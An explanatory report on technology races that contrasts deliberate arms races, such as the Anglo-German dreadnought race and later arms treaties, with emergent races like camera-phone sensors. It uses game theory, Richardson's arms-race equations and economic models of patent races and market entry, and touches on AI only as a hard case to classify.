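# Technology races that nobody chose: how market competition differs from an arms race, and what restrains each

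## Races that are chosen and races that are not

A technology race is a period in which several parties develop the same technology quickly and at the same time. People use the phrase for missiles, medicines, computer chips and, lately, artificial intelligence (AI). In some races, the competitors know each other and are trying to reach the same goal first. Other technologies advance just as fast without a shared goal or a fixed set of competitors, because many firms, buyers and tinkerers each do what suits them. The two processes can look much the same from outside, but they have different causes and restraints.

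### Battleships and camera phones

On 18 March 1912 Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the British navy, told the House of Commons how many battleships Britain would build. His figures, in Hansard's *Navy Estimates 1912-13* (1912), depended almost entirely on Germany's plans. Britain wanted a 60 per cent lead over Germany in dreadnoughts, the newest and largest type of battleship. German law provided for two a year, so Britain would lay down four and three in alternate years, making 21 in six years against Germany's 12. Britain would add two ships for every one Germany added to its programme. Germany did add ships, and by March 1913 the British programme stood at 25 against 14, as The Spectator (1913) reported, with two more to follow for every extra German one.

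Nobody gave a speech like that about the phone camera. Its sensor, the chip that turns light into a picture, came out of a NASA laboratory in the early 1990s, where the engineer Eric Fossum and colleagues wanted smaller cameras for spacecraft. In *Camera-on-a-Chip*, Fossum (2013) calls the market for portable devices "nearly unrecognized" in 1993. In 2000 Japan's two largest mobile operators turned down a Sharp phone with a 0.11-megapixel camera. The smallest operator, J-Phone, ordered 10,000 phones, only 2,000 of them with the camera. Those sold out within two weeks, according to Mobile Phone Museum's *J-Phone*, while the version without a camera stayed on the shelves. Nokia's phone cameras went from 0.3 megapixels in 2002 to 41 in 2013, according to Windows Blog's *The incredible history of Nokia camera phones in pictures* (2013). Manufacturers now make about seven billion of the sensors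 a year, and NASA's *Technology Originally Developed for Space Missions Now Integral to Everyday Life* lists cars, doorbells and dental imaging among their uses.

Nobody set the pace of the whole camera phone industry as a goal or chose where it would lead, though many of the people involved did plan. Fossum had suggested "portable video phones" to a reporter as early as 1995. In Silicon Republic's *Nokia sets sights on a bigger picture* (2005), a Nokia executive disagreed that buyers had received a camera they never asked for. He said that people wanted several functions in one device and that it was no accident they bought it. He may well have been right about his own product. But surely no one developing these phones planned for amateur footage of Saddam Hussein's hanging, one of the news events that Invention & Technology's *A Camera in Every Cell Phone* recalls.

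The battleships are an example of a *deliberate arms race*, a contest in which a few parties set their effort in response to a named rival, in order to match or beat it. Lewis Fry Richardson later put this mutual response into equations. The definition doesn't require weapons, so it also covers two drug companies that set their research budgets by watching each other. The camera phone is an example of an *emergent race*, a fast collective pace that results from many separate choices and that no participant set as a goal. "Emergent" describes only the overall pace, so a firm in such a race may still work frantically and may loathe a competitor.

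### Why people who would rather slow down keep going

An *externality* is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who acts. For each dreadnought that Germany added, British taxpayers paid for two more. Externalities can also be benefits, as when work on a sensor for spacecraft made better webcams possible.

*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), in which the economist Thomas Schelling develops a theory of such situations, begins with a professional ice hockey player whose brain was injured by a stick. Players still would not wear helmets. Many believed that a helmet would make them play slightly worse and so put them at a disadvantage against players without one. One told *Newsweek* that going without was foolish, that he did it because the others did, and that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear a helmet. That expected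 disadvantage is *competitive pressure*, the loss a participant expects if it moves more slowly or carefully than others. Even in hockey there were other reasons, since a star player blamed vanity and others feared ridicule.

The standard model of this trap is the *prisoner's dilemma*. Suppose two firms are developing the same product, and each can take its time over testing or hurry. The numbers rank the outcomes for each firm, from 3 (best) to 0 (worst).

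| | Firm B takes its time | Firm B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A takes its time** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **Firm A hurries** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If firm B waits, firm A gets 3 by hurrying and 2 by waiting. If B hurries, A gets 1 by hurrying and 0 by waiting. A should therefore hurry whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both hurry and get 1 each, although both could have had 2 by waiting. Any game has this structure if its payoffs follow the order T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to be the only one who hurries, R the reward for joint restraint, P the punishment when both hurry, and S the sucker's payoff for waiting alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that the argument requires each player to know only its own payoffs. The firms don't have to be hostile or mistrustful to reach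 this outcome, and a friendly conversation between them won't prevent it unless it changes the payoffs.

Repetition can change the result. The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row in 1950, and the pair did not simply defect throughout, "defecting" being the usual term for the selfish move. A player who expects to meet the other again has something to lose. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, proves an exact condition for the simplest form of threat, in which everyone cooperates until a breach comes to light and nobody cooperates afterwards. With no false alarms and no outside penalties, the threat works if, for every player,

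(1 − δ) × G ≤ δ × ψ × v

Here G is what a cheat gains in one round, v is what the cheat loses in each later round after cooperation ends, ψ is the chance that others detect the cheating, and δ (between 0 and 1) is how much a player cares about the next round compared with this one. If the numbers in the table are in millions of dollars, G and v are both $1 million. If others always detect cheating, δ has to be at least 0.5 for cooperation to last. If they detect it one time in ten, δ has to be at least 0.91, so only very patient players would keep the bargain. Much of the practical difficulty of agreements to slow down is in detecting cheating.

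Some races that look like prisoner's dilemmas are not. Dasdan recalls that the political scientist Robert Jervis also analysed arming as a *stag hunt*, a game in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other. In the table, this means swapping the 3s and the 2s. Joint restraint then holds by itself once both sides believe in it, and the danger is that a side will arm because it fears the other will, rather than because it is tempted by an advantage. Reassurance can therefore be enough to prevent a stag-hunt race, though it is never enough in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Both games can produce the same naval build-up, so an observer who counts only ships cannot tell which one the governments are playing.

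With more than two participants, the trap becomes a *collective action problem*, in which everyone would gain if all or enough of them made some effort or sacrifice, yet each does better by leaving it to the rest. Schelling's main addition was a number he called k, the size of the smallest coalition whose members come out ahead even if everybody else carries on as before. For example, in a group of ten firms, each firm that restrains itself might lose 3 and give each of the other nine a gain of 1. A firm is always 3 better off refusing, so none restrains itself, even though each would be 6 better off if all ten did. If four firms restrain themselves, each gains 3 from the others and loses 3, so it only breaks even. If five do, each gains 4 and loses 3, so k is 5. The five firms outside the coalition do better still, because each gains 5 and loses nothing, and the members have good reason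 to resent them.

Sometimes no group, however large, can benefit from its own restraint while others stay outside it. In Schelling's example of whaling, if enough ships hunt without limit, the whalers who hold back gain nothing, no matter how many of them there are. Roads are worse if there is an endless supply of drivers to fill whatever space the considerate ones leave. Shipowners who fund a lighthouse, however, can benefit as long as enough of them share the cost, even if many others use the light for free. Whether restraint by a few can work for a given technology may depend on whether they can benefit regardless of what others do, as with a lighthouse, or whether others will fill the space they leave, as on a road.

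### What the participants want

The dilemma describes only some of the people in a race, and three cases need keeping apart.

*Rivals who want to win* would turn down a mutual slowdown because it would take away their chance to win. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German naval programme, wanted a fleet strong enough to force concessions from Britain. A freeze at ten German ships to sixteen British would have suited Churchill, who already had his lead, better than it suited Tirpitz. For such a participant, the joint restraint in the table is worth no more than the race. In economists' patent race model, firms also want to win and spend money to be first to an invention, though they may regret how much they spend in total.

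*Rivals who compete but would all prefer a slower pace* are in a real prisoner's dilemma, as hockey players were over helmets. Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" is about this predicament. Their votes on a rule that bound everyone would identify such rivals. Taipei Times (2005) reported that hockey players almost always favoured a helmet rule in secret ballots but skated without helmets when there was no rule. Public declarations are weaker evidence in either direction. After one player was injured, a teammate announced that he would wear a helmet from then on, whatever anybody said, but Schelling noted that television viewers knew he did not.

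Many of the people in the camera phone's history had no rival in mind. Fossum's group wanted a camera that would survive radiation in space. David Schick, who ran a company of three, wanted dentists to have X-ray images without film. The person in the phone shop wanted pictures of the children. Each of them helped the technology along by inventing, adapting or paying, and none would have lost anything by going more slowly than somebody else. They faced no dilemma and would have seen no reason to vote for a slower pace. Their choices can still cause harm. Fossum mentions hard questions about privacy, and that harm falls partly on people who happened to be in front of the lens. It is an externality, but no competitive trap produces it, so a rule that only frees competitors from pressure on each other would not reduce it.

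Real industries mix the three. Competition among the sensor makers drove prices down so quickly that, by Fossum's estimate, probably every supplier lost money in 2001. The suppliers might have welcomed a slower pace, but their customers, who were getting cheaper cameras, would not have. So even when all the competitors would like to slow down, doing so may not make everyone else better off.

### Four questions for telling races apart

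The following questions were written for this report and are not an established test. An outsider has some chance of answering them.

1. Does effort respond to a named rival?
2. Is there a prize for being first?
3. Can a handful of parties bind everyone who matters?
4. Would the pace fall if one leading participant stopped?

The answer to the first question is yes for the navies, down to the individual ship, but only in some cases for phone cameras. Fossum calls one competing company a "nemesis" and urged American firms to win back part of the sensor business from Japan. But sales volume followed customer demand. Shipments of camera phones rose from 84 million in 2003 to 257 million in 2004, according to Telecompaper's *257 million camera phones shipped in 2004*, and no rivalry between two companies explains an increase that large.

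A *prize* is what the first or best competitor gains and the others do not. In a sea war it could be enormous. Churchill argued that navies should compare their strength by subtracting one fleet from the other. If sixteen ships meet ten and each side loses ten, one side has six left and the other has none. The prize went to the stronger fleet, not the earlier one. He thought it wasteful to build a ship before it was needed, because a design starts to go out of date as soon as it is fixed. In cameras, being early brought surprisingly little. Kodak built the first self-contained digital camera and was among the first with the new sensors, but its digital imaging business later collapsed. Fossum's company, Photobit, was sold in 2001, while its larger division was still unprofitable. The university that held the patent did better, because the leading manufacturers eventually paid for licences.

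The British and German governments controlled nearly all the warship building that mattered in the North Sea, although Churchill kept a reservation about what other powers might do. In the phone market, the three largest sellers in 2004, Nokia, Motorola and Samsung, together had 48 per cent of sales. An agreement among all three would have left out more than half the market, as well as the sensor makers.

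The fourth question is the hardest to answer because it concerns something that usually did not happen. Churchill promised in 1912 that Britain would match any German reduction, within limits. He proposed a "holiday" for 1913 in which Germany would drop three ships and Britain five. If Britain had kept its promise, a German reduction would have slowed the race considerably. The promise was never tested. Hansard (1914) records Churchill telling the Commons that German construction had not slowed at all and that a law of June 1912 had added three battleships. The camera phone provides better evidence because important participants did drop out or decline to start. Japan's two biggest operators refused the first model, AT&T never brought its sensors to market, Intel stayed out of the sensor business and Kodak mishandled its lead, yet output kept rising. These exits came at different times, some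 of them early, so they do not prove that a large simultaneous withdrawal would have made no difference, but they do suggest that the pace did not depend on any single company.

Whether a race was chosen matters for policy because each kind of restraint applies to different parties. A treaty applies to the governments that sign it, a company's promise to that company, and a product standard to everyone who sells in a given market. A government that mistakes an emergent race for an arms race may spend years negotiating with a rival who does not control the speed. If it makes the opposite mistake, it may regulate firms at home while a rival country keeps building up its navy. AI is harder to classify because a few leading developers watch one another closely, while far more businesses and users do not think about rivals at all. Dasdan argues that AI development has the structure of a prisoner's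 dilemma only if the payoffs meet certain conditions. Those conditions may hold for some groups of participants and not for others.

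## How deliberate arms races run and what has restrained them

Churchill promised to build two extra British battleships for each extra German one, so Germany knew in advance how Britain would respond to an increase. When both sides follow rules of this kind, each round of building provokes another. The rounds can shrink until the race settles down, or grow until the race can't be sustained. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began to describe this process in equations while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War.

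### Richardson's equations

Let x and y be the arms of two countries, measured for instance by yearly military spending, and let t be time in years. Richardson's model is

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of each equation is how fast a country's arms grow. The term ky is the country's reaction to its rival, and the larger k is, the more the country adds for every unit the rival has. The term −ax, which Richardson called fatigue, slows growth because existing arms cost money and taxpayers tire of paying for them. The constant g stands for grievance, which raises growth regardless of how many arms either side already has. It is negative if the country is content. For the other country, l, b and h correspond to k, a and g.

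Arms stop changing when the right sides of both equations equal zero, which happens at

x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl) and y = (lg + ah) / (ab − kl)

The countries will move towards this point if ab > kl, that is, if the product of their fatigue coefficients exceeds the product of their reaction coefficients. If k and l are 0.5, a and b are 1, and g and h are 10, both countries settle at 15/0.75 = 20. At that level, fear and grievance each add 10 a year to a country's spending, and fatigue takes away 20. If k and l rise to 1.2 and the rest stay the same, the formula gives −50, a level that neither country can reach, and spending grows without limit. Starting from zero, each country is spending about 320 after ten years and 2,700 after twenty. No real budget could sustain that growth for long, so something outside the equations, such as war or bankruptcy, would have to end it.

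In the model, if two aggrieved countries scrapped all their arms, x and y would be zero but would still grow at rates g and h, so the countries would start rearming at once. Contented countries can also race if they start with enough arms. With k and l at 1.2 and both grievances at −10, arms dwindle if both countries start below 50 and grow without limit if both start above it. Richardson suspected that much of what people call aggression (g or h) is really defensiveness (k or l), according to the lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*.

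The notes also give his test of the model on the years before 1914, with France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. Together the four spent £199.2 million on defence in 1909 and £289.0 million in 1913. The yearly increase rose from £5.6 million to £50.3 million. These increases lie almost on a straight line when plotted against total spending, as the model predicts for two similar alliances. The line meets zero growth at about £195 million, so on this reading the four countries' spending in 1909 was already just above the level beyond which it would grow faster and faster.

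But the graph has only four points. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) also points out that spending would grow in the same way if arms industries and officials pushed it up inside each country, without either government reacting to the other. Later attempts to estimate the equations from military budgets have found little evidence of stable reactions between countries. India and Pakistan seemed to fit the model better between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both tested nuclear weapons. Richardson himself said the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They are more useful for working out what would make a race stable than for predicting next year's budget.

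### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains that even a country with peaceful intentions can provoke a reaction, because many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Bars on a householder's windows alarm only burglars, but the navy Britain needed to keep its shipping lanes open could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies. Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis considers this half right, because the German fleet was aimed at Britain, but German colonies and trade were vulnerable to Britain whatever the British intended.

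In Jervis's account, the strength of the security dilemma depends partly on whether attack or defence has the advantage. If a country can spend less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack, each reaction is smaller than the one before and arms level off, as in the stable version of Richardson's model. The dilemma also depends on whether countries can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and combining the two conditions gives four situations.

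| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons look alike** | Most dangerous: peaceful states arm like aggressors and may strike first | A milder dilemma: peaceful states can often all be secure |
| **Defence is recognisable** | No dilemma, but aggression can still pay; others get some warning | Safest: states can protect themselves without alarming anyone |

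When defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones, peaceful governments can identify each other by what they buy. They can also keep their own forces small for longer, because an aggressor must first build offensive weapons and will usually be seen doing so. Negotiators can also ban the weapons that are mainly useful for attack and leave the others alone.

Nuclear missiles on submarines are Jervis's most striking example. One side's land-based missiles can destroy the other's on the ground, so each side has to keep track of how many the other has. Submarine missiles can devastate cities in retaliation but are of little use against other submarines, which an attacker would have to find first. If both sides rely on them, each can decide how many it needs without counting the rival's, provided that neither side gets good at hunting submarines and leaders don't treat a larger number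 as a political advantage in itself. Jervis acknowledges that some American strategists did treat it that way.

Offensive and defensive weapons are often hard to tell apart. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the world wars, said that the difference depended on which end of the weapon you were looking at. Anti-aircraft missiles seem purely defensive, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, adds that a strong defensive advantage can make reassurance harder, because all states, including aggressive ones, then buy defensive weapons, and a state can prove it is peaceful only by making a large concession. Leaders' beliefs about the balance between attack and defense may matter more than the balance itself. Before 1914 most leaders thought that attack had the advantage, but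 trench warfare showed that defense did.

### The British and German fleets

In the Anglo-German naval race, the two governments sought ratios that no pair of fleets, however large, could have satisfied. According to *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (Bönker, 2015), German navy laws of 1898 and 1900 laid the basis for a fleet with two capital ships, the largest class of warship, for every three British ones. Churchill's later standard was 1.6 British dreadnoughts for each German one. Under these ratios, if Britain had 30 ships, Germany would want 20, Britain would then want 32, and Germany would then want 21.

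Britain and Germany took some time to start responding mainly to each other. Until well after 1906, Britain built largely with France and Russia in mind. Germany moved to three large ships a year in 1906 and to four a year in 1908. Late in 1907 the British Admiralty proposed cutting its programme to two large ships. A year later it asked for at least six, and after a public campaign and a cabinet quarrel the government built eight. Fear that Germany was secretly speeding up its shipbuilding added to the alarm. Part of the evidence was a battleship begun early in Danzig, where the shipyard had asked for the contract ahead of schedule to avoid laying off workers.

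Britain outbuilt Germany because its government raised taxes to pay for ships, while the German government struggled to find new revenue. When the war began, Britain had 45 dreadnought battleships and battle cruisers built or under construction, and Germany had 26. Fatigue, in Richardson's sense, was evidently stronger in Germany. Bönker argues that clear-headed observers in both countries recognised the outcome almost as soon as the race became open, yet German naval leaders still refused to admit it in 1914. Shipyards wanted orders, and political parties, newspapers and navy leagues had made the fleet a matter of national pride.

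Britain and Germany did try to negotiate. Richard Haldane, the British war minister, went to Berlin in February 1912. Germany wanted a promise of British neutrality in return for accepting British superiority at sea, and Britain saw little reason to make that promise in exchange for a superiority it already had. Several German chancellors favoured a deal, but Tirpitz blocked it. Bönker dismisses the later talk of naval holidays as propaganda, a harsher verdict on Churchill's 1912 offer than its wording alone would suggest. He also concludes that the naval race did not cause the decision for war in 1914, though it damaged the diplomacy that preceded it.

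### The missile gap

Around 1960 the United States was racing to match a Soviet missile force that mostly did not exist. American intelligence had estimated in 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged such fears by boasting about his rockets, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" a theme of his presidential campaign. By September 1961, using satellite photographs, the intelligence agencies had cut their estimate of the current force to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably about four. A few years earlier, a Soviet air display had made the Soviet bomber fleet look larger than it was, and the American air force had expanded its own to more than 2,500 bombers.

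A mistake like this has the same effect in Richardson's model as a stronger reaction. Suppose that in the stable example, where both countries settle at 20, one country always believes its rival has three times as much as it really has. Its k is in effect 1.5 instead of 0.5. The race still settles, but at 100 for the mistaken country and 60 for its rival, which reacts accurately to what it sees. If the error is fourfold, the race never settles.

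The United States went on to deploy 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more. The false estimate can't explain all of this buildup, because Kennedy's government knew by the end of 1961 that the gap did not exist. Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, said in 1967 that the country had insured itself against what the Soviet Union might build, and that with better information it would not have needed so large a force. Satellites let each side count the other's missile silos, which removed one reason for overbuilding even before any treaty limited the missiles.

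### Washington, 1922

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan began another round of battleship building, but this time they stopped it by agreement. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington in November 1921 by proposing that the three navies scrap 66 capital ships, some old and some still under construction, totaling almost 1.9 million tons. The final terms were slightly looser. Japan kept a new battleship that Hughes had wanted to scrap, so the United States finished two more of its own and Britain built two. The powers still broke up most of the ships on the list, and the American navy sank the unfinished battleship *Washington* in target practice.

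The treaty of February 1922 set long-term limits of 525,000 tons of capital ships each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. It also stopped new battleship construction for ten years, with a few exceptions. Japan accepted three-fifths of the American total, and the United States agreed not to fortify its islands in the western Pacific. Jervis treats this bargain as an attempt to give both countries a defensive advantage. Without strong bases, the larger American fleet would have had trouble attacking Japan, while Japan's smaller fleet could not win far from home. A Japanese diplomat later described the aim as "a strength insufficient for attack and adequate for defense".

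Competition moved to smaller ships. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but did not limit the number of cruisers, and the navies were soon building them to the maximum size. Leaving the number open partly helped the bargain, because Japan could use cruisers, destroyers and submarines to wear down an American fleet crossing the ocean. A conference in 1927 failed to agree on cruisers, but another in London in 1930 limited them over the strong objections of Japanese admirals. Later that year an ultranationalist shot Japan's prime minister, whose government had accepted the terms, and the prime minister died of his wounds in 1931.

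Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which lapsed at the end of 1936. In 1937 Japan began building the battleship *Yamato*, designed to displace about 64,000 tons where the treaty had allowed 35,000. By then it wanted to expand in Asia, and a navy adequate only for defence was no longer enough. The treaty had reduced the number of battleships for about fifteen years, but it had not settled who would dominate the region. In Richardson's terms, the governments had lowered their arms levels, x and y, but Japan's grievance had grown.

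### Missiles with inspectors, germs without

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet. Inspectors from each side visited the other's bases, watched the destruction and could demand further visits at short notice. Americans also lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and monitored what left it. Satellite photographs would not have been enough, because the factory still made a permitted long-range missile, one stage of which looked from the outside like part of a banned one. Inspection raises ψ, the chance of detecting a cheat in the condition for repeated games given earlier.

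The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew from the treaty. Even if inspections had continued, they might have missed the new missile, because inspectors could visit only certain sites. For more than a decade, though, the inspections had allowed two governments that deeply distrusted each other to check that a whole class of weapons was gone.

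The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, had no inspectors. Governments promised not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, and a government that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's sponsors, then secretly enlarged its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many in institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992. Scientists from the programme later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. If they believed this, the treaty had failed to reassure them that the other side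 would comply, which is all that cooperation requires in a stag hunt.

Adding inspectors afterwards proved difficult. Negotiators spent years on a system of checks, but in 2001 the United States rejected their draft, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets. A laboratory that grows bacteria for vaccines has much of the equipment it would need to grow them for weapons, so an inspector has to look closely at the laboratory's work to tell the difference.

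### Conditions for restraint

Having few parties made these bargains easier but did not guarantee them. Britain and Germany failed to agree in 1912, while five governments reached a deal in Washington in 1922. There, Britain accepted equality with the United States, which it had never been willing to offer Germany, and all five governments had to consider war debts or taxpayers. More parties still make agreement harder, because a limit has to satisfy more pairs of rivals. Smith notes that in Richardson's model three countries can be unstable together even when each pair would be stable alone.

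Counting weapons worked best when they were large, slow to build and useful for little except war. A battleship spent years in a shipyard where foreign attachés could see it, so the Washington treaty managed without inspectors. Cruisers were harder to judge, and some Italian and Japanese ones exceeded the 10,000-ton limit. The amount of anthrax in a freezer is even harder to judge. James Lewis of CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, observes that even an accurate count doesn't show how well a country could use its weapons. Nuclear weapons depend on distinctive facilities that outsiders can observe. But Kreps, Brundage and colleagues point out in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that the civilian and military uses of AI are often indistinguishable.

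Governments also have to be able to hold their own side to an agreement, and to keep doing so. A German chancellor who wanted a naval agreement could not overrule Tirpitz. Japan's civilian leaders overruled their admirals in 1930, but their control did not last. The Soviet biological weapons programme was a different kind of failure, because the government itself broke the promise it had signed, and better control over its laboratories would have made no difference.

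A more basic objection from sceptics of arms control is that treaties only record limits the parties already wanted. Governments refuse terms that would hurt them, as Britain and Germany did in 1912, so high compliance may show only that a treaty required little. There is good evidence for this view. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the convention banning them existed, and Japan left the naval treaties once it wanted a larger fleet than they allowed.

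But what a government wants often depends on what its rival will do. In a prisoner's dilemma, a treaty that binds both sides can therefore change what happens without changing anyone's preferences. The best evidence that the Washington treaty did this is that the navies went on to build so many cruisers, the largest warships whose numbers it did not limit. They would hardly have done so if they had simply lost interest in competing. They stopped only where the treaty bound them all. The objection is stronger against treaties with rivals who want to win. No inspection system would have persuaded Tirpitz in 1912, or Japan in 1936, to prefer the existing balance of power.

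## Why competing firms spend and hurry more than they would together

The naval race gave British taxpayers little besides the ships. When two drug companies race for the same medicine, they may waste money too, but patients can get the medicine years earlier. A race between firms can therefore benefit everybody else even when it hurts the firms. The result depends on how much of a firm's gain from hurrying is new value and how much would otherwise have gone to a rival.

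### A race for one patent

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, modelled a race among identical firms that are all looking for the same discovery. Each firm pays an amount x at the start, which buys it a rate of discovery, h(x). A firm with a rate of 0.2 a year would need five years on average if it worked alone, though it might get lucky in the first month. The first firm to succeed wins a prize V, and the others get nothing. If r is the interest rate and a is the sum of the rivals' rates, a firm's expected profit is

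V × h / (r + h + a) − x

The firm's chance of winning is its share of all the rates, h/(h + a). The r in the formula discounts the prize for the time the winner has to wait for it.

Suppose one firm speeds up slightly. For each small unit it adds to its rate,

the firm gains V × (r + a) / (r + h + a)²

its rivals lose V × a / (r + h + a)²

all the firms together gain V × r / (r + h + a)²

The firm's own gain is larger than the joint gain by a factor of (r + a)/r. The firms as a group gain only because one of them gets the prize sooner. The rest of the firm's gain is a better chance of winning, which its rivals lose. The factor grows as the interest rate falls, because delay then takes little off the prize's value and most of the firm's gain comes from its better chance of winning. A firm in this model needs to know only how fast its rivals are working in total, not who they are, so the same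 waste can occur in an emergent race.

Suppose the prize is $100 million, the interest rate is 10 per cent, and h is 0.1 times the square root of x in millions, so that a firm has to spend four times as much to go twice as fast. Two firms that planned together would spend $4 million each. At that point, another dollar of research raises the pair's combined expected winnings by $1, but it raises those of the firm that spends it by $3, because $2 comes out of the other firm's expected winnings. If the firms are racing, each keeps spending until another dollar brings it only a dollar in return, which happens at about $12.3 million each.

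| | Each firm spends ($m) | All firms spend ($m) | Average wait (years) | Combined profit ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms planning together | 4 | 8 | 2.5 | 72 |
| Two firms racing | 12.3 | 25 | 1.4 | 63 |
| Four firms racing | 8.9 | 35 | 0.8 | 57 |
| Ten firms racing | 4.3 | 43 | 0.5 | 52 |

The two firms make $36 million each if they plan together and $31.5 million each if they race. If one kept to the plan while the other spent $12.3 million, the first would make $26.7 million and the second $41.6 million. These payoffs make the race a prisoner's dilemma.

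Loury proved that with two or more firms, each additional rival makes every firm spend less but makes the discovery come sooner, as in the table. In his model, if research pays only above some minimum scale, firms keep entering until the expected profit is zero. The industry then has too many laboratories, each too small to work at full efficiency.

So far the discovery has had value only to the winner. Suppose instead that it is worth S to society as a whole, counting patients, customers and later inventors as well as the firm. The return to society from a little more speed is then S × r / (r + h + a)², and the racing firms are too slow if S is greater than V × (r + a)/r. In the example each racing firm has a rate of about 0.35, so they are too slow if the discovery is worth more than about $450 million to society. If it is worth $1 billion, each firm ought to spend about $22 million, and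 the average wait would be just over a year. Racing firms respond only to the $100 million prize and take 1.4 years on average, while firms that planned together would take 2.5.

In practice the loser of a race often gets something, because it can copy the winner. Doraszelski (2008), in *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, added this to a similar model in which two firms pay for research as they go. In one example the winner receives 0.23 and the loser nothing. Each firm then makes an effort of 0.167, when 0.085 would be best for the pair. In another example the loser can copy at once and for free, so both receive 0.23. Effort falls to 0.073, when 0.129 would be best, because each firm would rather let the other do the work. Effort switches from too high to too low when the loser's payoff from copying equals the value of still being in the race. Firms in the same industry, with the same technology,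 can therefore put in too much effort when patents are strong and too little when they are weak.

### Business stealing

The same gap between private and joint gains affects decisions to enter a market. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, defined *business stealing* as existing firms selling less because a new one has entered. The new firm counts those sales as income, but for society they are mostly a change of supplier. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* examined 135 American metropolitan radio markets, where a station costs the same to run however many people listen. A new station that draws its audience from the others therefore adds its full cost but few new listeners.

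Mankiw and Whinston showed that too many firms tend to enter a market if they have to pay a set-up cost, sell the same product, and charge more than it costs to make one more unit. In one of their examples, seven firms enter where three would be best, and 26 enter where eight would be best. The loss is only 7.8 per cent of the potential gains from the market in the first case and 3.8 per cent in the second, because the extra firms also push prices down and because eight firms are the best number only where set-up costs are low. The loss is much larger if the firms fix prices after they enter. It can then reach half the potential gains, because newcomers add costs without lowering prices.

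Product variety has the opposite effect. A firm that offers something new gives customers a benefit it can't fully charge for, and if that benefit is large enough, too few firms enter. In some markets a newcomer also brings its rivals more business, and *Free entry versus socially optimal entry* (Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras, 2014) showed that in such markets too few firms always enter. An early camera phone, for example, may have helped competing manufacturers by getting people used to sending pictures. A crowded industry is therefore weak evidence of waste unless its firms sell nearly the same thing.

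### Suits, houses and helmets

In *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?* (2008), the Cornell University economist Robert Frank applies similar reasoning to *positional goods*, whose value depends strongly on how they compare with what others have. If some job candidates start wearing expensive suits, the rest make a worse impression in the clothes they already own. That harm is a *positional externality*. Every candidate may end up buying a better suit without changing anyone's chance of getting the job.

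People care more about how they compare with others for some goods than for others. In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, Frank asks readers to choose between a 4,000-square-foot house where everybody else has 6,000, and a 3,000-square-foot house where everybody else has 2,000. Most people choose the smaller house. But most prefer four weeks' holiday where others have six to two weeks where others have one. Frank concludes that people compete too hard over houses and give up too much free time to do it. A military arms race has the same structure, because governments care more about relative strength in weapons than in household spending, so weapons crowd out household spending. The house and holiday choices are hypothetical, so the answers are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

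Schelling's hockey helmets are Frank's favourite example. He wrote the Taipei Times column about the players' secret ballots, and he said in *The Darwin Economy* (2011), a talk about his book of that name, that the votes were often unanimous. However, Bleacher Report's *NHLPA To Blame For Safety Issues, Not The NHL* describes years of resistance by players before the National Hockey League (NHL) acted. About 70 per cent of NHL players were already wearing helmets in the 1978–79 season, before the league made them compulsory for new players (Barry, 2019, *Helmet holdouts*). Most players were therefore wearing helmets without a rule, which players in a strict prisoner's dilemma would not have done.

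The league then lifted the helmet rule for the 1992–93 and 1993–94 seasons, and almost nobody took his helmet off. One Calgary defenceman played without one for about ten games, then put it back on. By the second season only one player in the league, a veteran, was without a helmet. If going bareheaded had given a real advantage, players should have gone back to it. Most of them had probably grown up wearing helmets by then, so the old pressure to go without may have been largely custom and comfort. A rule against that kind of pressure may be needed only until the habit changes, whereas an advantage that comes from the game itself would return as soon as the rule was gone.

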